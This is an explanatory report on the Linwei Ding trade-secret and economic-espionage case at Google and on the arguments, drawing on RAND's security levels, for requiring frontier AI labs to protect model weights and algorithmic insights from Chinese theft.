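# Chinese Espionage Cases and the Argument for Securing Frontier AI Labs

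## What can be stolen from an AI company, and what counts as espionage

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, uses "frontier" for any model that matches or exceeds the best of its time, so the frontier moves as models improve. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole such a model would avoid the cost of training it.

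Since 2024, some people worried about AI safety, and others who want a tougher US policy towards China, have argued that AI labs must guard their models and research against Chinese theft. They rely heavily on criminal prosecutions, above all that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied confidential files while he had undisclosed ties to Chinese technology companies. The question is how far the known cases support the claims that China is stealing, or will steal, frontier AI, and that governments should therefore make the labs protect it. The answer depends largely on what each thief took and for whom, which phrases like "stolen AI secrets" leave unclear.

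### Weights, insights and infrastructure documents

The most complete thing a thief can steal from an AI company is a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things to run the model. One is computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, with a thousand making about 750 words). The other is the architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. The thief can then use the model, or train it further for another purpose, with no monitoring by the developer and no restrictions.

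A developer cannot get stolen model weights back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The defender's main natural advantage is the size of the weights, which run to terabytes for a frontier model and so give a lab some chance of noticing or blocking the copying.

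Algorithmic insights have no such bulk. They are knowledge of how to train better models more cheaply, and they sit in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), also includes methods for improving a model after its main training and for running it more efficiently, but excludes anything already public. Its example of what an insight is worth is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the core of that method before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

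For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate certain insights as more valuable, in some respects, than any single model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. At that average rate, a developer a year behind who stole all of that year's progress could get the same result with about a third of the computing power. A stolen insight is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could sell it to someone who has them. Some of the best insights are also short. Experts at the study's workshop thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

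Ding took internal infrastructure documents, which cover the chips, networks and software of the data centres that train models. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes hardware blueprints and the software platforms on which Google trains its large language models, material tied to the company's own AI chip, the tensor processing unit. Such documents are not enough to run a model, but a competitor with the means to build chips or a data centre could use them to design either with fewer false starts.

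How much that would help is open to dispute. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, the prosecution's side told the jury at Ding's trial that the information was valuable to rivals and to China, while a defence expert said nobody could replicate Google's technology with it.

Infrastructure documents and algorithmic insights overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count techniques for spreading a training run over many machines as insights, and a paper on data-centre software may well describe one. Weights are easier to distinguish from the other categories, since a thief either has the file or does not.

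### Trade secret theft and economic espionage

American prosecutors can in principle treat any of these things as a trade secret. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), takes in business, scientific and technical information in any form, on two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. (A lab that took no care of its weights could therefore lose the protection of this law along with the weights.)

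In October 1996, Congress created two separate crimes of taking trade secrets, set out in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and the section that follows it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, offers trial judges a model jury instruction for each crime, *23.14 Economic Espionage* and *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets*. Prosecutors must prove every element of the crime charged beyond a reasonable doubt.

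| | Trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. § 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending or receiving a trade secret without permission | The same |
| Who was to gain | Anyone other than the owner; the defendant must have intended this | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one; the defendant must have intended or known this |
| Kind of gain | Economic | Any |
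| Harm to the owner | The defendant intended it or knew of it | No proof needed |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No proof needed |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years a count | 15 years a count |
| Maximum fine for a person | $250,000 a count | $5 million a count |

Prosecutors who charge economic espionage must prove a foreign beneficiary, but they don't have to prove harm to the owner or a link to commerce, as they would for theft of trade secrets. They can also charge both crimes over the same secret, as they did with Ding, who faced seven counts of each. Both laws also cover attempts, conspiracies, and buyers who know that the secrets are stolen.

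The foreign beneficiary is the hardest element to prove, because it depends on what the defendant was thinking and because the law defines the beneficiary specifically. A "foreign instrumentality" is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A ministry plainly qualifies, but a private start-up does not qualify just because it is in Shanghai. Prosecutors would have to show that the government had such a role in the start-up, or that the thief expected the benefit to reach the government in some other way.

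Economic espionage, however, requires less state involvement than its name suggests. Ding asked the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported that Chhabria refused because he read § 1831 as containing no such requirement. The thief also does not have to hand anything over, and the benefit to a foreign government can be reputational, strategic or tactical. But the Ninth Circuit's comment on its own jury instruction, quoting earlier cases, limits § 1831 to thefts where there is evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated.

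Chhabria also held that prosecutors must tie the intended benefit to the Chinese government. A benefit only to China as a country, or to the thief's own finances, is not enough. The thief must also have had that intent at the time of the theft. At a later hearing, Chhabria found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what Ding did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Ding's theft convictions stood, but in August 2026 Chhabria acquitted him of economic espionage, ruling that no rational jury could have found the required intent proven, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

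Neither economic espionage (§ 1831) nor trade secret theft is a good proxy for state-run espionage, meaning theft that an intelligence service or other state body orders, pays for or directs. An engineer no state ever approached can commit economic espionage, for instance by stealing designs to build a computing service for a foreign ministry. And a state agent may be convicted only of trade secret theft if prosecutors cannot prove who the agent was working for. Counting § 1831 convictions could therefore overstate or understate how often China's government steals technology.

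### RAND's five security levels

Criminal law mostly applies after a secret has been stolen. For prevention, RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker a system at each level should be able to stop. It also gave a rough size for each class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
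| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
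| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The figures indicate orders of magnitude. SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how often the attacks they cover can be carried out. RAND estimates that each of the leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, and that they reserve the largest kind for a handful of targets. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5. It says a system at SL4 will "likely" thwart most attacks in its class, but says only that someone could plausibly claim the same for SL5. In 2024, it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

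Insiders, employees or contractors who misuse their access, are first covered at SL3. RAND notes that SL2 leaves them out even though they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. An engineer who copies files for his own start-up is therefore an SL3 problem, while a foreign intelligence service is normally an SL4 or SL5 problem. The two can overlap, because a service can recruit an engineer or get one hired. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal with planted employees mainly at SL4, where the lab divides its secrets so that no one person can reach them all.

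RAND based the scale largely on interviews with security and AI experts, who agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL1 and SL2 therefore describe fairly settled practice, but the higher levels, which matter most for a claim about China, are a reasoned compromise between differing views.

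The 2026 study applies the same five levels to algorithmic insights, with different measures at each. A lab can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

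## The Linwei Ding case, 2022 to 2026

### From notes to uploads

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to the documents he later copied, which makes him an insider in RAND's sense. Ding is a Chinese national who graduated from the Dalian Institute of Technology, moved to California at 23 and worked for two US chip-design companies before joining Google. At Google he worked on software that coordinates thousands of data-centre chips so that engineers can train a model in weeks instead of years. According to the news site The Wire China, he kept notes in the Notes app on his work laptop from his first day. Some were personal, but many contained text and screenshots pasted from Google's internal network.

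In August 2020, Ding began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China. By early 2022 the recruiter had put him in touch with six Chinese companies, but little came of the introductions. Meituan thought he had too little experience developing graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI companies train their models. Another company worried that Google's engineers might not adapt elsewhere because Google built so much of its own infrastructure.

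The recruiter then introduced him to Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that worked on data security and encryption. They spoke in May 2022. On 21 May, Ding turned 129 of his notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He did the same in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents, 55 of which prosecutors later called trade secrets. In June, Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding accepted but never told Google, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the final version of the charges.

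Pasting the text into the Notes app helped Ding escape notice. A member of Google's security team testified that it stripped out the author's identifier and the source folder, which Google's monitoring software used to recognise confidential files. Prosecutors presented this as evasion, but Ding had kept notes in the same app since 2019, so his use of it doesn't prove much about what he was planning.

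A more telling message, from August 2022, shows that Ding knew the documents were confidential. Yuan had asked him to brief Rongshu's engineers on Google's internal network, and had asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered that the documents were subject to such rules, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. In that exchange, however, he was offering Yuan a talk rather than documents.

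Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, he and Yuan planned to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They called the project Zhisuan ("smart computing") and sought $5 million to $8 million. In April 2023 they pitched it to three venture capital firms, all of which declined. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on how the system would work. Ding left Rongshu late that month and made the last upload in this series on 2 May.

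### Zhisuan and the approaches to state bodies

On 30 May 2023, Ding applied on behalf of Zhisuan, now his own venture, to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator that grew out of the Chinese arm of Silicon Valley's Y Combinator. Prosecutors said that he deceived the incubator as well as his employer, and that the product in his demonstration video was Google's technology. He also named as a referee a Google vice-president who had never met him, and gave a contact email address that he had set up himself. When MiraclePlus asked to speak to the referee, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took place.

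MiraclePlus admitted him. In October, Ding incorporated Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and hired two full-time employees and one part-time.

The evidence connecting Ding to Chinese state bodies comes from that autumn. In early November, he reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if the founder of MiraclePlus also took part. The next day he met officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan also signed a cooperation agreement with a university institute in Sichuan, under which the two would apply jointly for national and provincial research projects. On 17 November, Ding circulated slides that cited the Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI and its rules on generative AI.

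A week later he presented Zhisuan to investors at the MiraclePlus demo day in Beijing. He had just signed over 7% of the company to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for investment. In his slides, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms of tens of thousands of chips. The slides also listed as prospective customers the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon, a think tank of China's industry ministry and a research institute of China Mobile. A document he sent to colleagues said they needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and then adapt it to China's conditions.

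In December, Ding applied to a talent plan run by Shanghai's Xuhui district. Chinese government talent plans offer money or posts to experts who bring skills or technology to China. He wrote in his application that his product would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". An internal Zhisuan memo of 14 December proposed selling services to government agencies and state-controlled universities.

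### How Google found out

Google's monitoring detected Ding's uploads only once, after he had already uploaded more than 1,000 files. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded 66 more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Some contained information about employees, so Google's security staff suspected that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no other job. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material in his possession. The investigator closed the case.

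Ding had also left his employee badge with an intern, who scanned it at the entrance to his office building on 4, 6 and 8 December to make it look as if he was at work. Google had an alert for badge scans in one place and network logins from another, but it failed to flag the mismatch. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money in China. She also said that colleagues often swiped badges for each other after Google ordered staff back to the office.

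In December, Ding downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December. Two or three days later, someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Nobody has publicly identified the source. Google cut off his network access, searched the logs and found his uploads from 2022 and 2023. The next morning Ding entered the office with a guest badge, and his laptop recorded him deleting thousands of PDF files before Google locked it.

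Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks such cases, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". Google's security officials pointed to the roughly six million uploads and downloads they have to watch each day.

Google referred the matter to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents broke down Ding's door the next day, one day before his flight. They questioned him without reading him his rights, so the court later barred the interview from the trial. *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) reported his arrest that March on four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025, prosecutors raised the total to 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged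 Plan*.

### How much Ding took

Accounts of the case give very different figures for the size of the theft. Most of them are correct but count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | An early count of the confidential files Ding uploaded from May 2022 to May 2023 |
| More than 1,000 files | The count of the same uploads in the indictment of February 2025 |
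| 1,255 documents | The count that prosecutors used at and after the trial |
| About 14,000 pages | The length of those documents, including 4,374 screenshots |
| 105 documents | The ones that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 2,425 pages | The pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets, often given as "more than two thousand pages" |
| 66 files | The separate upload of December 2023, which no count covers |

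The prosecution therefore treated about one document in twelve, and one page in six, as a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives 14,000 as the number of files, while other accounts of the trial give it as the number of pages.

Prosecutors divided the 105 documents into seven categories of information, each corresponding to one count of each crime. Three categories concern Google's tensor processing units (TPUs): their components, the machines and systems built from them, and the software that manages them. Two concern the machines and software that Google built around GPUs from other makers. The last two cover a network card that moves data quickly between computers, and the card's software. All seven categories concern infrastructure, and none includes model weights.

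Such material is also valuable to Google's American competitors. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

### The trial

The trial opened in San Francisco on 12 January 2026. Prosecutors built their case on the timing of Ding's uploads. He uploaded about half of the 105 documents while Rongshu was recruiting him in 2022, and the rest around the time he and Yuan were starting the Zhisuan project in 2023. Prosecutors said he uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more technical detail. Their experts testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that Google had spent over ten years building, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

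For the espionage counts, prosecutors also had to connect the theft to a foreign government. They relied on the slides about national policy, the talent plan and the prospective state customers, and argued that Ding meant to help two state-controlled entities, one with an AI supercomputer and the other with custom chips. Prosecutor Casey Boome told the jury that it was not a crime to start a business in China or to want China to succeed, but that it was a crime to take Google's technology and then offer to help a foreign government build it.

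Ding's lawyers admitted that he had copied the documents, but argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that Google and the government were treating a breach of company rules as a crime. "You can be a bad employee," defence lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury. "That is not a crime." The defence said the notes were a personal record to help Ding remember his work.

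The defence attacked each part of the definition. It argued that some of the technology was not secret because it was already public in Google's patents. It also argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the rest, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, and the company's labels made little sense (one item marked confidential was a cartoon). Krsulich said the information had little value by itself, comparing it to one piece of a complex puzzle, and that the value came from the billions Google had spent on its data centres.

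The two sides directly contradicted each other on access. According to the indictment, Google had limited the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. The indictment also listed badge-controlled floors, logging of network activity and the confidentiality agreement that every employee signs. The law requires only reasonable measures, which a company can take while still leaving many documents open to its own staff.

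The defence's other main argument was that Ding had done nothing with the documents. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his lawyer Grant Fondo said in closing. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the alleged secrets to anyone, or even opened them after the upload. This matters for judging the harm, and it came up again at sentencing, but it is a weak defence to the theft charge because copying with the required intent is enough.

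The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026 after about three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Many accounts of the case still rely on that announcement, although the espionage verdict stood for less than seven months.

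### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

Judge Vince Chhabria had expressed doubts about the espionage charges before the trial. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360. In June 2025 he nevertheless refused to dismiss the charges, because § 1831 does not require a government to have sponsored the theft.

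That decision let the charges proceed on a narrow basis. Chhabria relied on a Zhisuan memo about marketing to public universities and municipal governments, which he considered enough to allege that Ding meant to serve government bodies directly. He was less persuaded by the theory that Ding had set out to advance China's national AI goals. Courthouse News reported that he found it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state, rather than himself through an opportunity the state was offering. The memo was apparently the one dated 14 December 2023, nearly eight months after the last upload that prosecutors charged.

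After the verdict, Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial on every count. One motion claimed that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that Chhabria rejected it in June 2026. Ding succeeded with a different argument, which was about dates.

The intent behind economic espionage has to exist at the time of the theft. Every count in the indictment covers a period from early June 2022 to 17 April 2023. The evidence of Ding's interest in state bodies dates from September to December 2023, so the earliest evidence of that intent comes more than four months after the last charged theft.

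Prosecutors tried to close this gap in two ways. At a hearing on 12 May 2026, they argued that Ding had committed the crime again in December 2023, when he downloaded the documents to his own computer. By then he had courted Lingang and the Chongqing officials, so he would have had the intent at the time of the theft. Chhabria did not accept that the download was a theft. He said each upload could count as one because Ding was taking different information each time, but in December Ding was only moving files he had already stolen. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* quotes him as saying he could not see how a change of medium could be a new crime.

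Chhabria also raised a procedural problem at the next hearing, in June, telling prosecutors that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Fondo said they could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

Their other argument was that the jury could infer Ding's earlier intentions from what he did in the autumn. Boome said that a reasonable jury could find he had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as far back as May 2022. Chhabria called that "too great a leap". Juries often infer a person's intentions from later conduct, and the twelve jurors here had apparently done so, but little in the evidence from the period of the uploads supports the inference. In 2022 Ding was looking for a job at a private start-up, and in April 2023 he was pitching to venture capital firms. He approached state bodies after those firms had turned him down and he had started again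 on his own.

Chhabria ruled in two orders. On 29 June 2026 he let the theft convictions stand and postponed the espionage question. The theft counts did not require a foreign beneficiary, and the judge found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

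On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. He called it "the rare criminal trial where the government managed to obtain a conviction" without enough evidence on one element of the crime, according to *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026). He wrote that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the Chinese government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. MLex quotes him as saying the evidence suggested only that, by the last months of 2023, Ding had "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

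The last remark concerns more than timing, because it implies that even the evidence from the autumn showed Ding looking for customers, some of which happened to belong to the state. In 2025, Chhabria accepted that a plan to provide services to government bodies could support the charge, but he was deciding only whether the allegation would be enough if prosecutors proved it. It is therefore less certain than the pre-trial ruling suggested that an engineer who steals designs to sell a service to a ministry commits economic espionage.

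Ding's poor prospects as a businessman also helped him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling described his efforts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Adams and Brown (2026), two defence lawyers commenting on the decision, similarly argue in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof that the theft was meant to help a foreign government.

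An acquittal of this kind means only that the evidence was too weak for a rational jury to convict. The theft itself remains proven. Chhabria found that prosecutors had not shown that Ding wished to help the Chinese state during the period they charged, but he did not find that Ding had no such wish. A ruling about one engineer's intentions also reveals very little about what China's government seeks to obtain by other means. Because the decision set aside the jury's verdict, the Ding case is no longer a proven example of theft for the benefit of the Chinese government.

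### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

With only the theft counts left, the two sides argued over how much loss Ding had caused or intended, because the federal sentencing guidelines for such crimes depend heavily on that amount. Prosecutors relied on intended loss. The defence replied that Google had lost nothing and that nobody could show Ding had meant to cause it a financial loss. On that view, the guideline range would be zero to six months. The defence asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Ding's lawyers also cited Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his start-up going.

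On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. The lower figure is more likely to be right because Miller covered the case for a specialist legal news service, but only the written judgment would settle it.

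Ding is appealing his conviction, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October. Prosecutors can also appeal the espionage acquittal. Because a jury had already convicted Ding, an appeals court that disagreed with Chhabria could restore the espionage verdict without a second trial. The Justice Department did not say at the time of the acquittal whether it would appeal, according to The Next Web, and MLex's report mentions only Ding's appeal.

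The State Department then sanctioned five companies linked to Ding on 19 October 2026. Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus investment funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns. The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and allows sanctions on foreigners who commit, support or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets. It had first used the act only in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

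The measures are severe for an investment firm. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the listing for one of the funds, which freezes its property under US jurisdiction, bans all transactions with it except imports of goods, and restricts loans from US banks. Americans also may not buy significant amounts of the sanctioned entities' shares or debt. The Treasury issued general licences at the same time that permit some otherwise forbidden dealings, as OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) records.

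The sanctions do not re-establish the finding that Ding acted for the Chinese state. The State Department did not have to prove its grounds to a jury, and those grounds concern theft and investment. They are also in tension with the prosecution's case. At trial, prosecutors said Ding had deceived MiraclePlus, among others, with a false demonstration and an invented referee. Nine months later, the State Department named MiraclePlus among those that had taken part in or supported the theft, because it had funded Zhisuan in exchange for a stake.

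China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) described Ding as convicted of economic espionage, although Chhabria had acquitted him of it two months earlier. Beijing expressed strong opposition to the sanctions the day after Washington announced them, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

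## How the cases are used to argue for lab security

People were warning that China was spying on American AI labs before the Ding case became public. On 4 March 2024, two days before prosecutors announced the charges, Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen feared such spying. He compared the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most mental work as well as people) with the Manhattan Project, from which Soviet spies stole the secrets of the atomic bomb. The charges against Ding gave people with such fears a case to cite. By 19 March, Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) was using him as its example of the spies and disloyal employees that fast-growing AI companies had to worry about. It also reported that he had shared the secrets with two Chinese companies, though prosecutors never showed that he had.

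### The five premises

Advocates rarely spell out every step between a case like Ding's and a demand for better security. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Thieves have taken AI secrets for China. This would be false if the material was not secret or did not matter to AI, or if the thieves took it for someone with no link to China.
2. The Chinese state is behind the theft or profits from it. This would be false if the thieves acted for themselves or for private companies, and the state gained nothing from it.
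3. The known cases are a small part of the total. This would be false if companies and investigators caught most thefts.
4. People who took documents could take model weights. This would be false if labs guarded their weights in ways that would stop someone who can copy ordinary files.
5. Mandatory security would prevent the theft. This would be false if the required measures did not stop the thieves who actually threaten the labs.

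The conclusion is that governments should make the labs protect their models and research.

The phrase "for China" can make the second premise seem to follow from the first. Ding's theft convictions stand, and the judge found that he meant to benefit himself and his start-up in Shanghai. His case therefore supports the first premise if "for China" includes a private Chinese company. Linking the theft to the state takes further evidence. The second premise also combines two claims that call for different defences. A government that orders thefts can choose its target, send a team and try again if the team fails, but one that only benefits when an engineer goes home to found a company is limited to what the engineer brings.

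Someone can want secure labs without accepting all five premises. If they expect China's intelligence services to make AI their top target within a few years, they can argue from what those services will want and are able to do, without relying on a past case. The best-known version of the argument is largely a forecast of this kind.

### Who has made the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He wrote that the labs were handing the secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "on a silver platter", and that on the current course the leading Chinese AGI labs would be in San Francisco and London. He argued that a finished model is a file, so a rival who copies it gets the result of trillions of dollars and decades of work.

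Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4's weights would do China little good, and worried more about leaked research. He estimated that better algorithms make computing power go about three times further each year, so the secrets labs would discover before AGI could be worth a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power. He thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so by his figures a year of leaked insights would cancel out the controls.

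He predicted that labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and public evidence can't settle whether he was right, because a successful leak may leave no trace. He also believed that China's leaders had not grasped the importance of AGI and so had not made their greatest effort. He expected private security to fail once they did. He cited a security expert's estimate that, even after a private crash programme on security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert said that bringing the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project.

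*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay co-written by Jason Matheny, then RAND's president, was more cautious. It took no position on how close AGI was, but urged governments to prepare options for when AI begins to speed up its own development. It said governments would need enough access to the leading models to decide whether to take "extraordinary measures to secure them".

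The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, concentrated on coerced employees. In Center for AI Policy's *You Can’t Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Cybersecurity*, the author relays an intelligence officer's view that a Chinese citizen working at a US technology company would have no real choice if the CCP ordered the theft of a model. Coming home without it would probably mean prison for the employee and the employee's family. One anonymous officer's opinion is thin support for a claim about so many people. (The article also gets the first name of the FBI director, Christopher Wray, wrong.)

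Covino and Delaney, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, started their argument from America's small lead over China. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cited expert estimates that Chinese AI was only seven to ten months behind. They thought American investment and chip export controls could preserve or widen the gap, but only if the labs protected what they had built. They were mainly concerned with models that a lab uses internally before releasing them, which China might want to sabotage as well as steal.

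Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants US labs to have the option of SL5 security within three years. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She stressed that this was her own impression, since labs don't publish their levels. She thought algorithmic secrets were even harder to protect than weights, because a secret can be a couple of lines of code.

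Yusuf Mahmood, director of AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs President Trump's AI agenda, made the hawkish case to a House committee in April 2026. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) argued that China lacks the capital, talent and chips to compete fairly and so must increasingly steal. He described two main routes into a lab, compromised insiders and hacking, and argued that each makes the other more dangerous. An insider can tell hackers where to look and then cover up the evidence. He added that stolen trade secrets often take considerable work to exploit, but that a thief can use stolen weights immediately.

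Six days later, the former CIA officer Tom Lyons told the Senate Judiciary Committee that American companies were competing against "the largest intelligence apparatus in the world". He complained that the government treats a national security problem as a matter of corporate compliance (Macias, 2026, *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*). He argued that nobody would expect companies to pay for their own protection if a foreign army were operating inside the United States.

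If the state should defend companies as it would against a foreign army, as Lyons's comparison suggests, then it should do much of the work and pay much of the cost, which is a different conclusion from making security mandatory. Former officials similarly told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One (2026). Thiergart suggested incentives, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations, for labs that reach a given security level. On distillation, Mahmood wanted government to develop standards with industry and help companies that ask for it. Aschenbrenner went furthest and expected the government to take charge. These advocates therefore argue least directly for the premise that mandatory rules would prevent theft, even though their descriptions of the threat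 often appear in support of such rules.

They also use the Ding case in different ways.

| Advocate | Date | Reference to Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Without his name, as a Chinese national who stole "key AI code" from Google; a footnote describes how he did it |
| Center for AI Policy | Undated | None in the passage on coerced employees, which relies on the intelligence officer |
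| Covino and Delaney | 2025 | As a former Google employee facing charges, alongside a 2023 breach at OpenAI |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Without his name, as an engineer who took documents on "classified chip design" |
| Mahmood | April 2026 | By name, as the main example of theft by an insider |
| Lyons, as reported by Macias | April 2026 | The article attributes a claim about Ding to Lyons, but quotes none of his words on the case |

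Mahmood relies on the case most. Aschenbrenner and Thiergart use it briefly to illustrate how weak security is at a company known for good security, and their arguments don't depend on it.

### Why people worried about AI and people worried about China agree

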